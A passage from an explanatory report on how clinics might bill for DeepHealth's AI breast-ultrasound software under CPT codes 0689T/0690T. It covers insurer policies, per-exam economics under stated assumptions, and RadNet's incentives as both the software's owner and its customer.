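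A Category III code offers a chance of payment. The AMA's *CPT® Category III Codes* (2026) describes these as temporary codes for collecting data on new services. They have no relative value units, so each insurer decides whether to pay and how much. The AMA stresses that listing a service does not mean the AMA has found that it works.

To get a Category I code, a service needs FDA clearance where the law requires it, wide use across the country and published evidence of efficacy. DeepHealth has the clearance, and RadNet's rollout will increase use, but DeepHealth has not yet published its breast study.

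### The code DeepHealth points to

In the announcement, Axente refers to an existing Category III code for quantitative ultrasound tissue characterization but doesn't give its number. Two codes match. Both definitions begin "Quantitative ultrasound tissue characterization (non-elastographic), including interpretation and report", where "non-elastographic" excludes maps of stiffness. They differ in what follows:

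| Code | Rest of the definition | How a clinic bills it |
|---|---|---|
| 0689T | "obtained without diagnostic ultrasound examination of the same anatomy" | By itself |
| 0690T | "obtained with diagnostic ultrasound examination of the same anatomy" | On top of the code for the exam |

The relevant code is almost certainly 0690T, because the FDA cleared the lesion analysis for patients having a diagnostic ultrasound. Both codes were due to expire in 2027, but ACR's *CPT 2027 Anticipated Code Changes* lists them as extended to December 2032.

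The definition includes "interpretation and report", so the signed report should probably mention the software's analysis. The University of Washington's *2025 Ultrasound CPT Codes* (2025) has a similar reminder that the report for a color Doppler code needs to mention color.

### What Medicare and Anthem do

Medicare has no national price for 0689T. Coding Ahead, a reference site for billers, lists its status as "Carriers Price the Code", which means the regional contractors who process Medicare claims set the payment. National tables like the *CY2026 MPFS Final Rule Impact Tables non-7xxxx series* show such codes as $0.00, but Medicare may still pay for them. A clinic would need to ask its contractor about 0690T specifically, and a hospital would need to ask separately because Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments under a different system.

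The position is unlikely to improve much in 2027. Both codes stay in Category III, so they will still have no relative value units.

A permanent (Category I) billing code can make a large difference to payment. AuntMinnie's *CMS finalizes Medicare reimbursement for Caristo's coronary plaque analysis* reports that for one AI analysis of heart scans with such a code, Medicare set a 2026 rate of more than $1,000 in offices and imaging centers and $950.50 in hospitals.

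Anthem's *Quantitative Ultrasound for Tissue Characterization* (2026) classifies both ultrasound codes as "investigational and not medically necessary" for every use. Anthem objects that most studies are small, that results vary with the operator and equipment, and that no randomized trials compare the technique with standard care. The studies the policy discusses cover tumor response to treatment, liver fat and fetal lungs. None tests software for telling benign breast lesions from cancers, so DeepHealth could argue that Anthem hasn't considered its kind of product, but it would need published results to do so.

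Other insurers set their own policies, and a patient's contract can override the insurer's general policy. A clinic should check how each insurer that covers a large share of its patients treats code 0690T before counting on any income from it.

### Whether the software's output fits the definition

It is unclear whether the word "quantitative" applies to DeepHealth's software. The software produces a box, five descriptors and a BI-RADS category, none of which measures tissue. The lesion's size comes from the sonographer's calipers.

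Anthem distinguishes quantitative ultrasound from ordinary grayscale images, which give qualitative information about anatomy. Quantitative ultrasound measures how sound waves interact with the fine structure of tissue, such as how quickly the sound weakens as it travels. DeepHealth's software starts from the grayscale images. The related MRI codes also support a narrow reading, because their definitions list fat, iron and water content as examples of what the analysis measures.

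There is also a reasonable case that 0690T covers DeepHealth's software. The code's definition doesn't require a particular technique or a numerical result. *CPT® 0690T, Under Quantitative Ultrasound Tissue Characterization*, a summary from AAPC, a professional body for medical coders, describes a provider who uses imaging data and software "to analyze tissue quantitatively". DeepHealth's software reports its answers as words but calculates them from pixel values. Anthem itself counts a fetal lung test as quantitative ultrasound, and that test analyzes the texture of ordinary DICOM images.

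The AMA (2022) also applied the code to a single nodule in a teaching case, coding a thyroid exam as the usual ultrasound plus 0690T. A question in the AMA's *CPT Knowledgebase* (2022) is closer to DeepHealth's case because it concerns AI software that characterizes a breast lesion during a limited ultrasound of a lump. Billing departments can get the AMA's official answer by subscribing. However, the question is based on the premise that the software characterizes the tissue "quantitatively", and whether DeepHealth's product does so is in dispute.

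Koios Medical bills under the same codes. AuntMinnie's *Koios touts CPT codes for ultrasound AI decision-support software* reports the company's claim that a cancer research facility in New York used them to raise its professional fees by more than 30% and its technical fees by more than 10%. This suggests some insurers accept AI analysis of breast lesions. But Koios DS places each lesion on a sliding scale, and BU-CAD and CadAI-B Dx give a malignancy score, so the case for calling these three tools quantitative is stronger than it is for software that gives only a category.

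On balance, billing 0690T for DeepHealth's software is defensible, but a clinic can't safely assume that insurers will accept it. An insurer could pay at first, then decide that the service didn't meet the code's definition and ask for its money back. Before sending the first claim, a clinic should get DeepHealth's reasoning in writing and ask its main insurers whether they accept it.

### How many exams RadNet counts

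In the July announcement, Axente estimated that more than 700,000 breast ultrasounds a year at RadNet's centers "may be eligible for reimbursement". On RadNet's August earnings call, Kees Wesdorp put the number at nearly 1 million. He didn't explain the difference in his prepared remarks.

The higher figure fits the other numbers on the call. RadNet expects its thyroid and breast software together to cover about 40% of its more than 3 million annual ultrasounds, or at least 1.2 million. Subtracting about 250,000 thyroid exams leaves about 950,000 breast exams. If there were only 700,000 breast exams, the software would cover about 32% of all ultrasounds.

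The figures may differ because the higher one includes more exams without a lesion, since Wesdorp described the software as supporting all breast ultrasounds. Billing those exams under the code would be the hardest to justify, because the software would have no lesion to characterize. Neither figure separates screening from diagnostic exams.

Reimbursement depends on the insurer's policy, according to a footnote to the announcement, so an exam that "may be eligible" may still not be paid for. When RadNet bought See-Mode, Axente quoted Howard Berger as saying that a code made only "a portion" of its thyroid exams eligible.

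### What one exam could earn or cost a clinic

DeepHealth has not published a price for the software, so this calculation assumes a fee of $8 per exam. It also assumes that a radiologist's time costs $5 a minute and that a clinic receives $100 per breast ultrasound, including $40 for the reading. If the clinic's fees rose as much as those of Koios' customer, it would gain $12 on the reading and $6 on the scan, or $18 per exam. That figure is optimistic because it is based on a vendor's account of one customer.

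In the earlier example of a radiologist reading 40 exams a day, the tool saved 0.3 minutes per exam if each took two minutes to read, and 1.4 minutes if each took five. These figures subtract the time spent on extra checks and false alarms.

| Per exam | Two-minute reading | Five-minute reading |
|---|---|---|
| Value of radiologist time saved | $1.50 | $7.00 |
| Software fee (assumed) | −$8.00 | −$8.00 |
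| Result if no insurer pays extra | −$6.50 | −$1.00 |
| Extra payment (assumed) | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Result if insurers pay extra | $11.50 | $17.00 |

With these numbers, the clinic loses money unless insurers pay for the code. A lower fee or a larger time saving would change that, so a buyer can redo the table with DeepHealth's quote and the clinic's own reading times. The saved minutes are worth money only if the radiologist reads more exams or works fewer paid hours.

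The clinic may not keep the savings forever. *RadNet*, an investigation by McLean, Ford and Wadsten for Hunterbrook Media, notes that Medicare's 2026 fee proposal included a 2.5% "efficiency adjustment", a cut meant to reflect faster delivery of care. If AI makes reading faster everywhere, Medicare could lower the basic fee too.

### What it could cost insurers and patients

Insurers and patients pay for any care that follows the reading. By the earlier estimate, the software flags eight more cancers and raises 38 more false alarms per 1,000 patients, which would mean 46 extra biopsies if each additional flagged patient has one. The second column uses the smaller possible gain of two cancers.

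The assumed cost of a biopsy is $1,000, including laboratory work. Medicare's 2026 rate for ultrasound-guided fine needle aspiration, which draws out cells through a thin needle, is $132.27. But radiologists usually take a larger core of tissue from a suspicious breast lesion, which costs more.

| Per 1,000 exams | Eight more cancers flagged | Two more cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extra payments for the code, at $18 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
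| Extra biopsies, at $1,000 | $46,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $64,000 | $58,000 |
| Total per extra cancer flagged | $8,000 | $29,000 |

The biopsies cost more than twice the amount billed under code 0690T. An insurer that refuses to pay for 0690T, as Anthem does, still covers biopsies at any clinic that uses the software, so it avoids only the smaller cost.

Savings would offset some of the cost. If all 46 patients skipped one $100 repeat scan, that would save $4,600 per 1,000 exams. Radiologists would also dismiss some of the false alarms without a biopsy. Whether $8,000 is good value depends on how much earlier the diagnosis comes.

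Patients pay part of the cost through deductibles and copayments, and a woman with a false alarm also goes through a biopsy and waits for the result. RadNet already charges some patients directly for AI. McLean and her colleagues report that it offers mammogram patients an AI reading for $40, down from $60 in some areas, and that fewer than half of those offered it accept. For breast ultrasound, DeepHealth's announcement mentions only insurance payments.

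### RadNet as owner and customer

RadNet owns the software's maker and its distributor, and its centers would collect the insurers' payments. For RadNet, the $8 fee is largely a transfer between two of its divisions, so it could make money on exams where an outside clinic would lose money, even if insurers paid nothing extra.

If insurers paid $18 per exam, RadNet would receive $12.6 million a year for 700,000 exams, or $18 million for 1 million. Either amount is less than 1% of the roughly $2.4 billion that RadNet expects its imaging centers to bring in during 2026, according to figures in Byerly's summary of the November call. But the extra costs would be small, so most of the payment could be profit.

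RadNet's own centers are also an important customer for its software division. They accounted for about half of the division's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to McLean and colleagues. Based on Byerly's figures, their share was about 35% in the third quarter of 2026, when outside customers provided $21.4 million of the division's $32.9 million in revenue. RadNet is buying ONRAD, a radiology company that had agreed to license DeepHealth's products, so the division may soon have one fewer outside customer.

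McLean and her colleagues wrote for a publisher whose affiliated fund had bet against RadNet's stock. They quote the chief executive of Lunit, a competitor, as saying that nobody buys from RadNet because it competes with its customers. That is an exaggeration, given the outside revenue, but the concern is still real for an independent imaging center, which would be paying a rival. Such a center should check what the contract lets DeepHealth do with the center's exam data.

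The best argument for this arrangement is that RadNet uses its own product. If the drafts are poor, its centers lose time, and their staff can report the fault directly to the developers. RadNet also has the data to test the software, and publishing good results would help the service qualify for a Category I code.

The argument against this arrangement is that centers get paid for using the software whether or not it helps the patient. A center that does its own biopsies also earns a fee for each one, including those that follow a false alarm. RadNet decided to install the software everywhere before publishing its results, and wide use also counts toward a Category I billing code.

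RadNet probably has a stronger incentive to make readings faster than to make them more accurate. It benefits from saved time almost immediately, but a missed cancer may take years to appear, and insurers and patients pay for most of the false alarms.

Insurers could check the results themselves. When a clinic bills 0690T, the insurer can follow that patient's later claims for biopsies and cancer treatment and compare them with those of similar patients whose clinics don't use AI. Category III codes exist to collect this kind of data. But clinics have little reason to submit a code that an insurer never pays, so a blanket refusal like Anthem's also makes the missing evidence harder to collect.
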